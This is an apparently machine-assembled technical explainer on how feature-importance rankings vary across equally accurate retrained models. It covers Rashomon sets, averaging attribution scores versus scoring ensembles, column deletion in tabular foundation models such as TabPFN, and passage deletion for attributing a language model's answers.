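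## Retraining on the same inputs: models that predict equally well and rank inputs differently

Two neural networks can learn from the same inputs, predict equally well and still rank the inputs differently. A new random seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training examples, can be enough to cause this, and so can a new sample of data. Analysts therefore also retrain networks without removing any input, to see how much a ranking depends on the particular network they trained.

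The three-input example can produce such a pair. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1, so the best model, 1.5 X₁ + 1.2 X₂ + X₃, has a risk of 1. Compare it with two other models:

- Model A: 2.0 X₁ + 0.7 X₂ + X₃
- Model B: 1.0 X₁ + 1.7 X₂ + X₃

Each model's predictions differ from the best model's by 0.5(X₁ − X₂), which is usually small because X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9. Both models have a risk of 1.05 and explain 88.2% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 88.8% for the best model. Their permutation importance scores differ much more.

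| Input | Best model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 4.50 | 7.80 | 2.10 |
| X₂ | 2.88 | 1.05 | 5.61 |
| X₃ | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

X₂ ranks last in model A and first in model B. An analyst who trained only one of these models would have no reason to suspect that the other ranking was possible.

### The range of reliance among good models

Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same incident. The Rashomon set makes the idea precise. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define it as all the models in a class F whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest loss in the class, L\*:

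Rashomon set(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L\* + ε }

The class could be all networks with a given architecture, or all linear models. Fisher and colleagues use the set to extend model reliance from one model to a whole class. Their measure, model class reliance, consists of two numbers:

- MCR₋(ε) is the lowest reliance on the input among the models in the Rashomon set.
- MCR₊(ε) is the highest.

If the highest reliance is small, no good model depends much on the input. If the lowest is large, every good model does.

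In the three-input example, with a tolerance of 0.05, the reliance of linear models on X₁ ranges from 2.10 to 7.80, on X₂ from 1.05 to 5.61, and on X₃ from 1.55 to 2.45, measured as a difference in loss. Models A and B lie at the ends of the first two ranges. The third range is narrow because no other input can replace X₃.

The ranges depend on the tolerance. When the tolerance is raised to 0.43, the retraining score of X₁, the set includes the model 2.55 X₂ + X₃, which does not use X₁, so the lowest reliance on X₁ falls to zero.

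Finding these extremes is feasible for linear models, but Apicella and colleagues note that computing the exact Rashomon set of a neural network is generally intractable. Instead, they train many networks and keep those that perform nearly as well as the best one. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) lists other ways to find good networks, such as training on resampled data or perturbing the weights of a trained network. Any such collection contains only the models that the search found, so its range of scores may be much narrower than the full range.

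Models of different types can also rank inputs differently when they predict the same classes. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of such models on 24 datasets. The rankings differed substantially in more than a third of cases, and tree-based models agreed more with each other than with linear models. The models did not necessarily compute the same function, because models that choose the same class can still return different probabilities.

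### How much networks with different seeds disagree

Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, networks that differed only in their starting weights had an average accuracy of 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Yet pools of similarly accurate networks failed to agree unanimously on the class of up to about half the test images. That share is high partly because an image counts even if only one network differs from the rest. Two networks that are each wrong on about 13% of the images can disagree on at most about 27%.

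They then compared attributions from pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same example, using plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation. On three tabular datasets, the highest-scoring inputs generally overlapped less when the starting weights differed than when only the order of examples or the dropout differed. On images, the source of randomness mattered less. The tabular and image experiments used different architectures, so either the data or the architecture could explain this difference.

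On the tabular data, changing the starting weights also spread the networks' accuracy more widely than reordering the examples did, so fewer networks came within a given tolerance of the best. Those few disagreed more than the larger sets produced by reordering. The number of good networks is therefore a poor guide to how much they disagree.

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports rank correlations between SHAP rankings from different training seeds, where 1 means identical rankings. On data from elite leagues, the average was 0.909 for a neural network and 0.990 for a random forest. Both values are high, but a rank correlation can stay high even when the top inputs change order. With ten inputs, swapping the first and second lowers it only from 1 to 0.99.

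Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, used 47 inputs to predict whether medical shipments travelled by air. They repeated the training 20 times and compared the top five inputs in each of the 190 pairs of SHAP rankings. They measured overlap as the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap averaged 0.38 for their baseline neural network, or between two and three shared inputs out of five. It averaged 0.80 and 0.76 for two kinds of tree ensemble, or between four and five. Each repetition also used a new split of the data into training and test sets, so the seed alone did not cause all of this variation.

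Some of the variation can also come from the scoring method. SHAP scores usually depend on a random sample of examples, so they can change between runs on the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) varied the training seed and the SHAP seed separately. On datasets of 392 and 988 examples, retraining the model generally changed the scores more than rerunning SHAP did, but on two datasets of about 45,000 examples, rerunning SHAP changed them more. For a transformer trained on one of the larger datasets, about consumer credit, two SHAP runs on the same network and the same person disagreed on the top input in 42.9% of comparisons. An analyst should therefore score one network several times before attributing differences between networks to their training seeds.

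### A distribution of scores

Model class reliance gives the extremes, but not how common they are. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, proposed a distribution of scores that also reflects variation in the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) outlines the method, which an analyst can use with almost any importance measure:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, which has as many examples as the original data but draws them with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
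2. Find the Rashomon set for that sample.
3. Compute the input's importance in every model in the set.
4. Repeat with many samples and combine the scores into one distribution.

A high score that appears in only a few models or samples has little weight. In the paper's tests, the distribution separated relevant from irrelevant inputs and captured the true importance better than earlier methods. But the method requires the complete Rashomon set, which at the time was available only for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models. For deep networks, the closest practical substitute is to train several networks on different bootstrap samples or with different seeds, score each one and average the scores.

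*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, gives a simple argument for averaging. When good models rank two inputs in opposite orders, as models A and B do, no method can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change after retraining, and one that stays the same will contradict one of the models. The only alternative is to leave the two inputs tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

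Caraker and colleagues prefer to average SHAP scores over at least 25 models and accept ties between equivalent inputs. If the inputs differ slightly in importance, the number of models needed to separate them is about

M = 2.71 σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average difference between the two scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. With Δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, this gives 17 models. If the differences follow a normal distribution, an average over that many models still has about a 5% chance of putting the inputs in the wrong order.

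### Averaging scores or averaging predictions

The average of several models' importance scores can be stable and still be wrong. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues, 2026) compares this average with the score of an ensemble, a single predictor that averages the models' outputs. For leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), the ensemble's score comes from comparing an ensemble of models trained on all inputs with an ensemble of models trained without the input being scored. Both strategies use the same trained models, so they need the same amount of training.

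In the three-input example, models A and B have opposite errors, so averaging their predictions gives exactly the best model. Suppose the reduced model is the best possible without X₁. A and B each have an excess risk of 0.05, so each gives X₁ a LOCO score of 0.38 instead of the correct 0.43. Averaging the two scores still gives 0.38, and including more models with the same excess risk would not change that. Scoring X₁ with the averaged model gives the correct 0.43.

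For the error in a LOCO score, Paillard and colleagues arrive at the same difference in excess risks as Zhao and Williamson's rule, plus sampling error:

estimated score − true score = 𝓔₋ⱼ − 𝓔 + O(n^(−1/2))

Here 𝓔 and 𝓔₋ⱼ are the excess risks of the full and reduced models. The formula requires only that the models' losses approach those of the best predictors, at any speed, and that the best predictors' losses have finite variance.

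The earlier theory for LOCO requires the trained model's distance from the best predictor to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of examples. Paillard and colleagues doubt that large networks meet this condition. They cite a textbook result that such networks typically converge more slowly than n^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, this rate is n^(−1/22), and halving it takes about four million times as many examples, compared with 16 times for n^(−1/4).

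If this convergence rate holds for real networks, excess risk remains the main source of error at any realistic sample size. The rate may be too pessimistic, because the outcome may depend on a few combinations of the inputs, which Paillard and colleagues accept could speed up convergence. Sun and Raskutti's rate for certain wide networks is much faster, which shows how strongly such results depend on their assumptions.

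Averaging scores reduces their random variation but leaves the average excess risk unchanged, whereas averaging predictions lowers the excess risk. Under squared error, an ensemble's excess risk equals the average excess risk of its members minus the average squared distance between their predictions and the ensemble's. But the error in a LOCO score depends on the difference between two excess risks, and lowering both doesn't necessarily shrink that difference.

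### The factor for an ensemble, and a gap in its proof

Paillard and colleagues claim a more specific result for squared error. For an ensemble of B models, they state that the error in the ensemble's score is the error in the averaged score multiplied by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/B

plus sampling error. Here ρ is the correlation between the outputs of two models, not between two inputs. With ten models and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 0.55, so the ensemble would remove 45% of the error. More models can't bring the factor below ρ, so networks that make nearly the same mistakes gain little from averaging.

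The proof divides excess risk into squared bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains in the average prediction over all possible trainings, and variance measures how much predictions differ between trainings. An ensemble has the same bias as its members, but its variance is smaller by the factor above. The proof then says that the bias terms cancel. Let b² and v be the squared bias and variance of a full model, b₋ⱼ² and v₋ⱼ those of a reduced model, and c the factor. Apart from sampling error, the two errors are:

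- Averaged scores: (b₋ⱼ² − b²) + (v₋ⱼ − v)
- Ensemble: (b₋ⱼ² − b²) + c (v₋ⱼ − v)

Subtracting one line from the other cancels the bias terms, but the claim is that the second line equals c times the first. That generally requires the full and reduced models to have the same squared bias, which the stated assumptions don't guarantee. It also requires both kinds of model to have the same output correlation. The last line of the appendix proof gives another factor, 1 + (1 − ρ)/B, which is presumably a misprint because it would mean that ensembles increase the error.

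The table shows the consequences for invented values with c = 0.55.

| Full model (b², v) | Reduced model (b₋ⱼ², v₋ⱼ) | Error of averaged scores | Error of ensemble | Error implied by the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.10 | 0.02, 0.20 | 0.100 | 0.055 | 0.055 |
| 0.02, 0.10 | 0.06, 0.16 | 0.100 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| 0.02, 0.14 | 0.06, 0.10 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.000 |

In the last row, the averaged score is correct only because the errors from bias and variance happen to cancel. The ensemble reduces the error from variance but not the error from bias, so its score is worse. The claimed factor is a reasonable approximation when bias is small compared with variance, as it may be for flexible models, but it isn't guaranteed in general. The evidence for ensembles is therefore largely experimental.

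### Tests on three simulated functions

Paillard and colleagues generated data from three standard test functions, with irrelevant inputs added to bring the total to 20. One function, known as Friedman 1, depends on five inputs:

Y = 10 sin(π X₀X₁) + 20 (X₂ − 0.5)² + 10 X₃ + 5 X₄ + noise

The noise had the same variance as the signal. The neural network had three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 8 units and over 3,500 weights. The comparison also included random forests. For each function, the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and treated scores estimated from 100,000 examples as the true scores.

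With 512 examples, scoring an ensemble of networks gave smaller errors in the LOCO scores than averaging the individual networks' scores, for all three functions. It also separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better. On Friedman 1, the averaged scores sometimes varied less across datasets, but they were biased enough that their total error was higher.

Training each network on a different bootstrap sample gave the ensemble a larger advantage than changing only the starting weights. When only the training randomness varied, networks benefited more from ensembling than forests did, which fits the evidence that networks are more sensitive to their random seeds.

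The tests suited ensembles in one respect, because both types of model could learn the functions almost perfectly from enough noise-free data. Little of their error therefore came from an inability to represent the function, which all the members share and averaging can't fix. The inputs were also independent in Friedman 1 and had a correlation of only 0.3 in the other two functions, far below the 0.9 in the three-input example.

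Ensembles also improved SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to a model's loss. SAGE's error combines differences in excess risk over all subsets of the inputs. The usual version fills in missing values from the whole dataset, and its theory also assumes that no combination of input values is extremely rare, which would be false for strongly correlated inputs.

### Why conditional permutation gained little

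For conditional permutation, the ensemble's score was about as accurate as the average of the individual models' scores. The method computes both losses with the same model. If the replacements are accurate, the model's squared distance from the best predictor is the same on average for real and altered examples, so it cancels when we subtract one loss from the other.

The score depends linearly on the remaining model error, so averaging the models before scoring has the same effect on that error as averaging their scores afterward. In the three-input example, conditional permutation gives X₁ a score of 0.57 times its weight. Models A and B score 1.14 and 0.57, which average to 0.86 after rounding. Their ensemble has a weight of 1.5 on X₁ and also scores 0.86. With finite test data and imperfect replacements, the average score and the ensemble's score can differ slightly.

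In these simulations, errors in modelling how the inputs depend on one another did not appear to be the main limitation. An analyst who can generate accurate replacements has less reason to build an ensemble for this purpose.

### Proteins and body mass index

The largest test used real data from the UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers. Paillard and colleagues predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people from proteins in their blood. Of 2,922 proteins, they kept the 50 with the strongest individual linear associations with body mass index. The ensemble was ten LightGBM models, which are made of decision trees, so this test doesn't show how deep networks would perform.

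The ensemble explained 62% of the variance in body mass index, while the individual models explained 54% on average. An individual model's excess risk was therefore at least 8% of the variance on average, which is large when the aim is to measure what one protein adds to the other 49.

Both strategies gave high LOCO scores to proteins with known links to obesity, including leptin, a hormone from fat cells that helps regulate appetite. The ensemble also gave high scores to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors and whose levels tend to be lower in people with more body fat. When the researchers averaged the individual scores instead, the error bars for these proteins (one standard deviation across five splits of the data) largely overlapped zero.

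This agrees with earlier biological research, but nobody knows the true scores, so the test can't measure the error of either strategy. The ten models were also not equally good versions of one model, because each was trained on a different bootstrap sample and with very different settings, with learning rates from 0.01 to 1 and maximum tree depths from 5 to 30. Some of the ensemble's advantage may have come from offsetting badly chosen settings, which an analyst could have tuned instead.

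Scoring 50 proteins by LOCO with ten models each takes 510 trainings, and repeating this on five splits of the data takes 2,550. That many trainings is practical for small tree models but not for most large networks.

### Disagreement that an ensemble hides

X₁ has a permutation importance of 4.50 in the ensemble of models A and B, but 7.80 and 2.10 in the individual models. The ensemble's score doesn't show this difference. For a scientist studying population importance, the difference is mostly noise to remove. But if a bank makes decisions with model B alone, the ensemble's score describes a model the bank doesn't use.

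The disagreement can also show the bank that it has a choice of models. If X₁ were a sensitive input, such as a person's age, the bank could use model B instead of model A and rely less on that input without losing accuracy. A single score for the ensemble would not reveal this option.

Caraker and colleagues describe a lender that has to give a rejected applicant the main reason for the decision. Income and debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, so retraining the same type of model could change which of them ranks first. An ensemble would make the stated reason more stable, but the applicant would not learn that equally accurate models gave different reasons.

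Reporting the spread of the members' scores alongside the ensemble's score requires no further training. Apicella and colleagues recommend giving the standard deviation across models, or the share of models in which each input is among the most important, and treating examples on which the models strongly disagree as uncertain. Close agreement does not guarantee that the scores are right, because if every network is too small to learn an interaction between two inputs, the networks can agree closely on the wrong scores.

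## Deleting a column from the context of a tabular foundation model

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) takes a lot of computation for neural networks because each reduced model must be trained separately. A tabular foundation model avoids this retraining. Its developers train one network on a very large set of tables. An analyst then gives it the labelled rows of a new table, called the context, along with the test rows to predict, and the network returns predictions without changing its weights. To obtain a reduced model, the analyst deletes a column from both the context and the test rows and runs the network again.

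*TabPFN* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach for classification tables of up to about 1,000 rows and 100 inputs. The company Prior Labs now develops the model, and its *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a version for tables of up to a million rows. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) introduced an open alternative of the same name, which works similarly.

### Pretraining on invented tables

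TabPFN-3 learned entirely from synthetic tables. Pretraining repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random network of variables in which some variables depend on others through random functions.
2. Generate rows of data from it, and choose some variables as inputs and one as the outcome.
3. Hide the outcome in some of the rows.
4. Adjust the weights so that the network predicts the hidden outcomes better from the remaining rows.

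The collection of processes that can generate these tables is called the prior. The network learns to approximate the Bayesian prediction

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, φ) p(φ | D) dφ

where D is the context and φ is one possible process. The formula averages the predictions of all the processes in the prior, and gives more weight to those that are common in the prior and fit the context well.

For example, suppose every pretraining table followed Y = bX + noise, with b and the noise drawn from standard normal distributions. Given n labelled rows in which X has a mean square of 1, the ideal network would predict x times the least-squares slope, multiplied by n/(n + 1). It would shrink the slope by 20% with four rows and by 1% with 100.

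### LOCO without retraining

In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) used column deletion to compute LOCO scores. With p inputs, this takes p + 1 runs of the network.

In the three-input example, if X₁ is deleted from the context, a good foundation model with enough context rows would predict about 2.55 X₂ + X₃, and X₁ would score about 0.43. If the analyst instead kept X₁ in the context and shuffled it only in the test rows, the network would still give it a coefficient of about 1.5, and the score would be the permutation importance, 4.5. The network's weights are the same in both calculations, but the prediction rule can adapt to the missing input only when the context changes.

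Deleting a column can also change predictions for a reason unrelated to the information the column contains. TabPFN-3 groups each column with two neighbours before processing it, so removing one column changes how others are grouped. By default, the model averages eight runs with differently arranged and transformed columns, which should reduce this effect.

The network must process the whole context again after each deletion. According to Prior Labs, one run of TabPFN-3 with a million context rows takes about 107 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, LOCO for 100 inputs would take three hours with one run per deletion and a day with the default eight. The model can store its calculations for a context and reuse them for new test rows, but deleting a column makes those calculations invalid.

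Rundel and colleagues also used deletion for Shapley values. Kernel SHAP normally keeps the full model and fills in the missing inputs with values from other rows. They instead deleted the missing columns for each subset, and called this "exact retraining". They measured the computation by the number of pairs of rows the network compares. In their experiment, with 256 context rows and 128 test rows, one run compares 65,408 pairs, so all 64 subsets of six inputs take about 4.2 million comparisons. Filling in each missing value ten times would take about 21 million.

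On three classification datasets, deletion almost always gave a smaller error than filling-in for the same number of comparisons. But the definition of error favoured deletion, because Rundel and colleagues treated Shapley values from refitting on every subset as exact. Filling-in keeps the full context and assumes independent inputs, so its scores can converge to different values however many samples it uses.

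### Explaining other models

Deleting columns can also help explain a model that isn't a foundation model. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) put the predictions of the model f they wanted to explain in the outcome column of the context. They kept only the inputs in S, and TabPFN estimated E[f(X) | X_S] from them, which is the quantity that conditional filling-in computes. This method doesn't require training a surrogate network.

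Olsen and Christensen compared deletion with a shortcut that keeps the full context and marks the missing inputs as missing in the test rows, so it needs only one context. They measured error as the average squared gap between f's prediction and the estimate from each subset. On a dataset of abalone measurements with seven inputs, the same version of TabPFN had an error of 1.14 with deletion and 6.50 with the shortcut. Assuming that the inputs were independent gave 8.68. They suggest that the shortcut did badly because TabPFN's pretraining tables rarely had entire columns missing. Adding rows with missing inputs to the context reduced the shortcut's error to 1.19, still above the 1.14 from deletion.

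TabPFN with deletion was the most accurate method on three of five real datasets. On the other two, f was a tree-based model, whose predictions jump at each split. Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse on these two, but its error on the wine dataset was at least 0.129, compared with 0.071 for separately trained random forests. Deletion does not reduce the number of subsets to evaluate. For a dataset with 14 inputs, and therefore 16,384 subsets, the calculation took about three days with eight runs per subset, or 11 hours with one.

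### A simulation with known importance

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether scores from a foundation model match population importance, which the experiments above don't show. They used simulated data for which they could calculate the true values. They compared TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 with three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) and an elastic net, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients.

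Every input follows a standard normal distribution and has one of four roles:

- A signal input affects the outcome.
- A redundant input forms a pair with a signal input, and the outcome depends on the average of the two.
- A proxy is correlated with a signal input but has no effect of its own.
- A null input is unrelated to everything else.

Tables with ten inputs have two signals, one redundant input, one proxy and six nulls. Tables with 50 have five times as many of each. For a linear outcome with ten inputs and a correlation of 0.9 within pairs, the formulas of Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give these true values:

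| Input | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal with a proxy | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Its proxy | 0.81 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Each member of the redundant pair | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Each null input | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 48 scenarios combine 200 or 1,000 context rows, 10 or 50 inputs, correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9, and four kinds of outcome. The outcome is linear, responds to an effect only above a threshold, mixes curved functions such as x² and sin 2x, or consists entirely of products of two effects. In every scenario the inputs can explain 80% of the variance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen ran each scenario 50 times, with 2,000 new test rows each time, and compared the estimated scores with the true ones in three ways:

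- Support recovery takes as many top-scoring inputs as have positive true importance, and gives the share that are correct.
- Rank recovery is the rank correlation between estimated and true scores, leaving out the null inputs.
- Magnitude error scales both sets of scores so that their absolute values add up to 1, and takes the root-mean-square difference.

Support recovery uses the true number of important inputs, which an analyst with real data wouldn't know. Rank recovery has a ceiling below 1 when true values tie. In the table above, the redundant pair has equal true values, but its estimates will almost never be equal, so even a correct ordering gives a correlation of only 0.95.

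The comparison depends heavily on the type of importance, as the results for the curved functions show. The tree column gives the range across the three programs.

| Importance | Measure | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Support | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774 to 0.845 | 0.549 |
| Marginal | Rank | 0.921 | 0.911 | 0.809 to 0.868 | −0.028 |
| Marginal | Magnitude error | 0.014 | 0.019 | 0.053 to 0.098 | 0.139 |
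| Conditional | Support | 0.896 | 0.912 | 0.903 to 0.908 | 0.517 |
| Conditional | Rank | 0.809 | 0.823 | 0.743 to 0.779 | 0.210 |
| Conditional | Magnitude error | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.027 to 0.031 | 0.163 |
| Shapley | Support | 0.914 | 0.906 | 0.896 to 0.906 | 0.485 |
| Shapley | Rank | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788 to 0.816 | −0.039 |
| Shapley | Magnitude error | 0.055 | 0.056 | 0.057 to 0.061 | 0.207 |

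### Marginal importance

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen estimated marginal importance by deleting every column but one and comparing the resulting predictions with a constant. The foundation models' advantage was clearest for marginal importance, on all three measures and for every outcome where the measures apply.

When the outcome consists only of products of inputs, no input helps predict it alone, so every score should be zero. The absolute scores added up to 0.07 times the outcome's variance for TabPFN-3 and 0.32 times for TabICLv2, compared with 1.7 to 6.5 times for the boosted trees. A tree model fitted to a single useless column can predict much worse than a constant, which produces a large negative score. The elastic net had the lowest total, 0.007, but only because it learned almost nothing about the outcome. Even with all the inputs, its excess risk was 0.81 times the outcome's variance,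 compared with 0.80 for a constant prediction.

### Conditional importance

Conditional importance was measured with LOCO. For every kind of outcome, the foundation models ranked the inputs better on average than each tree program and estimated their relative importance more accurately. They were not consistently better at identifying which inputs mattered. For the products, average support recovery was 0.82 for both foundation models and between 0.79 and 0.83 for the trees.

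The foundation models did clearly worse than the trees in one difficult scenario, which had products, 1,000 rows, 50 inputs and a correlation of 0.9. Support recovery was about 0.67 for TabPFN-3 and 0.57 for TabICLv2, compared with an average of 0.75 for the trees. Fifteen inputs have positive conditional importance, so TabPFN-3 identified about 10 of them, TabICLv2 between 8 and 9, and the trees about 11.

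Most of the 15 are hard to detect. Ten belong to redundant pairs, and according to the formulas in the paper, removing any one of them leaves only about 0.8% more of the outcome's variance unexplained, because its partner remains. Removing any one of the other five leaves about 3% more unexplained. With perfect models, 2,000 test rows could still distinguish 0.8% from zero, since the standard error would be about 0.2%. The mistakes therefore come mainly from the models' imperfect predictions.

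This result is consistent with the foundation models' better predictions elsewhere, because a model with lower excess risk can give worse LOCO scores if that risk changes unevenly when different columns are removed. Across all scenarios with products, the foundation models had average excess risks of 0.22 and 0.27 of the outcome's variance, compared with 0.40 to 0.55 for the trees.

### Shapley values

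For the Shapley comparison, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen used SAGE with conditional filling-in, which keeps the full context and averages the predictions over the missing inputs. The comparison therefore didn't test column deletion.

The foundation models and the trees did about equally well, probably in part because the estimates were noisy, as SAGE used only 128 test rows in each repetition. For linear outcomes, all six methods had magnitude errors between 0.044 and 0.047, although XGBoost's excess risk was more than eight times the elastic net's. Sampling error common to all the methods would explain such similar results. For products, where the models' predictions differed more, the error was about 0.057 for the foundation models, 0.059 for CatBoost and 0.084 for XGBoost.

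### Limits of the comparison

The tree models may have been at a disadvantage because of how Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tuned them. They tried ten combinations of settings on the full table and reused the best one, including the number of trees, for every reduced model. A model with enough trees for 50 inputs can badly overfit when it has only one input. They say this choice may account for some of the foundation models' advantage in marginal and conditional importance, but they didn't measure how much. A foundation model has no such settings to reuse, which is a practical advantage, but the simulation doesn't show that it would beat trees tuned separately for each subset of inputs.

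The amount of computation required also limited the design. Estimating marginal and conditional importance for 50 inputs takes 101 runs, each with a different set of columns. The 12 scenarios with 1,000 rows and 50 inputs needed 60,600 of these runs per foundation model, not counting the repeated runs that each model averages. To save time, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen averaged four runs of TabPFN-3 instead of eight, and computed SAGE only for ten inputs. With 200 rows and 50 inputs, they computed LOCO scores for only 30 of the inputs.

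The simulated inputs are continuous and normally distributed, and each is correlated with at most one other. Real tables often have categories, missing values and many related columns, and their test rows may come from a later period than the training rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report on the successor to TabPFN-3, tested the new model on a benchmark that includes such tables. Tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still did better than the new model on very large tables and on tables whose test rows came from later periods or unseen groups. When the benchmark left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, the new model matched the best alternatives on later periods and unseen groups.

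### Estimates and assumptions

A prediction from a foundation model combines the evidence in the context with assumptions learned from the pretraining tables. In the example where every pretraining table followed Y = bX + noise, the influence of these assumptions fades as rows are added, provided the new table also follows a straight line. If the true relationship is Y = X² and X is symmetric around zero, the best-fitting line has a slope of zero. The network would then predict about the same outcome for every row, however large the context. Deleting X would barely change the loss, so X would score about zero even though it completely determines the outcome.

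Real pretraining collections are far more varied, but variety alone doesn't guarantee that predictions converge on the right answer. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) shows that as context rows are added, the random variation in a fixed network's predictions disappears if no single row has much influence. The systematic error can disappear only if the predictions depend mostly on context rows close to the test row. The transformer architecture of the original TabPFN did not ensure this. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a similar problem for estimates of treatment effects, where the prior can cause a bias that fades very slowly or not at all. Neither paper shows how large the error would be in a LOCO score.

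Olsen and Christensen's experiments show the influence of pretraining more directly. TabPFN did well when they deleted columns and badly when they marked the same columns as missing, although the test rows held the same information in both cases. It also did worse at reproducing models whose predictions change abruptly. Every learning method has such biases, and random forests, for instance, approximate a smooth curve with steps. But an analyst can change a forest's settings more easily than a foundation model's pretraining.

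The simulation may have suited the foundation models for the same reason. Its outcomes are simple functions of a few variables plus noise, much like the tables that step 1 of pretraining generates. Prior Labs improved the wave-like functions in TabPFN-3's pretraining tables, and one of the simulation's curved functions, sin 2x, is wave-like. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen did not test how the results change with data unlike the pretraining tables.

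With enough data, deleting X₁ should give nearly the same prediction as keeping it and averaging over its plausible values given the other inputs, so comparing the two predictions is one way to look for problems. Pretraining doesn't guarantee that they agree, because it rewards accurate predictions of one outcome at a time. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) proposes measures of inconsistency across columns. Large disagreement would suggest a problem with at least one of the predictions, but close agreement wouldn't prove that either is right.

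Training a conventional model on the reduced table checks the foundation model's reduced prediction more directly. Suppose that without X₁ the foundation model has a squared error of 1.53 on a very large test set, while a tuned tree model has 1.45. The foundation model's reduced prediction then has an excess risk of at least 0.08, which inflates the score for X₁ unless the full prediction has a similar excess. Checking the full prediction takes one more training, whose result can be reused for every input. Checking all p columns takes p + 1 trainings, as many as ordinary LOCO, but checking only the few inputs on which a decision depends takes far fewer.

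## Deleting passages from the prompt of a language model

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives each possible next token a probability based on all the text before it. The text it receives, called the prompt, often includes source material such as news articles or search results. A user may want to know which passages led to the answer.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) is impractical here. In TyDi QA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the average article has 166 sentences, so LOCO would require training a large network 167 times to explain one answer. It's also unclear what each training run would leave out, because the sentences of a prompt aren't columns in the model's training data. The third sentence of one prompt doesn't correspond to the third sentence of another, so the scores are local to each prompt, and averaging them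 by position wouldn't give a useful global ranking.

A language model accepts texts of many lengths, so an analyst can delete a sentence from the prompt and run the same network again, much as they can delete a column from the context of a tabular foundation model.

### A regression on random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, which has five steps:

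1. Divide the supplied text into passages, usually sentences.
2. Keep each passage with probability ½ and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on the shortened prompt and record the probability it gives to the original answer.
4. Convert this probability p to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and therefore suit a linear regression better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 between 32 and 256 times, then fit a linear regression that predicts the log-odds from which passages were present. Its coefficients are the scores.

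The regression is a LASSO, whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The method resembles LIME, but gives every combination of passages the same weight. The regression was worse at finding influential passages when it used SHAP's weights, especially with few runs.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. An ordinary regression would need at least 98. But an answer usually depends on only a few passages, and then the number of runs a LASSO needs grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the number of passages and k is the number that matter. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 32 runs take 32 times as much computation as generating the answer. The runs can take place in parallel, and the same runs can score any statement in the answer.

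The method scores a statement using its probability given the prompt and the answer so far, which can hide the statement's source. If the answer is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may appear to depend on no passage, because the model can work out the age from the first sentence.

### Two sentences that state the same fact

Suppose a prompt has three sentences, and the model's answer is the year a bridge opened. Sentences A and B both state the year, and sentence C describes the opening ceremony. The log-odds of the answer are 4 if at least one of A and B is present and −4 if both are missing. Including C adds 1 to the log-odds in either case.

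Deleting only A or only B from the full prompt leaves the log-odds at 5, while deleting only C lowers them to 4. Deleting one sentence at a time therefore ranks C first and gives a score of zero to A and B, the only two sentences that contain the year.

Random deletion sometimes removes both A and B. Adding A raises the log-odds by 8 in the four combinations without B and has no effect in the four with B. An unpenalized regression on all eight combinations therefore gives A a weight of 4, the average of the two effects.

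| Sentence | Deleted alone | Regression on random deletions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

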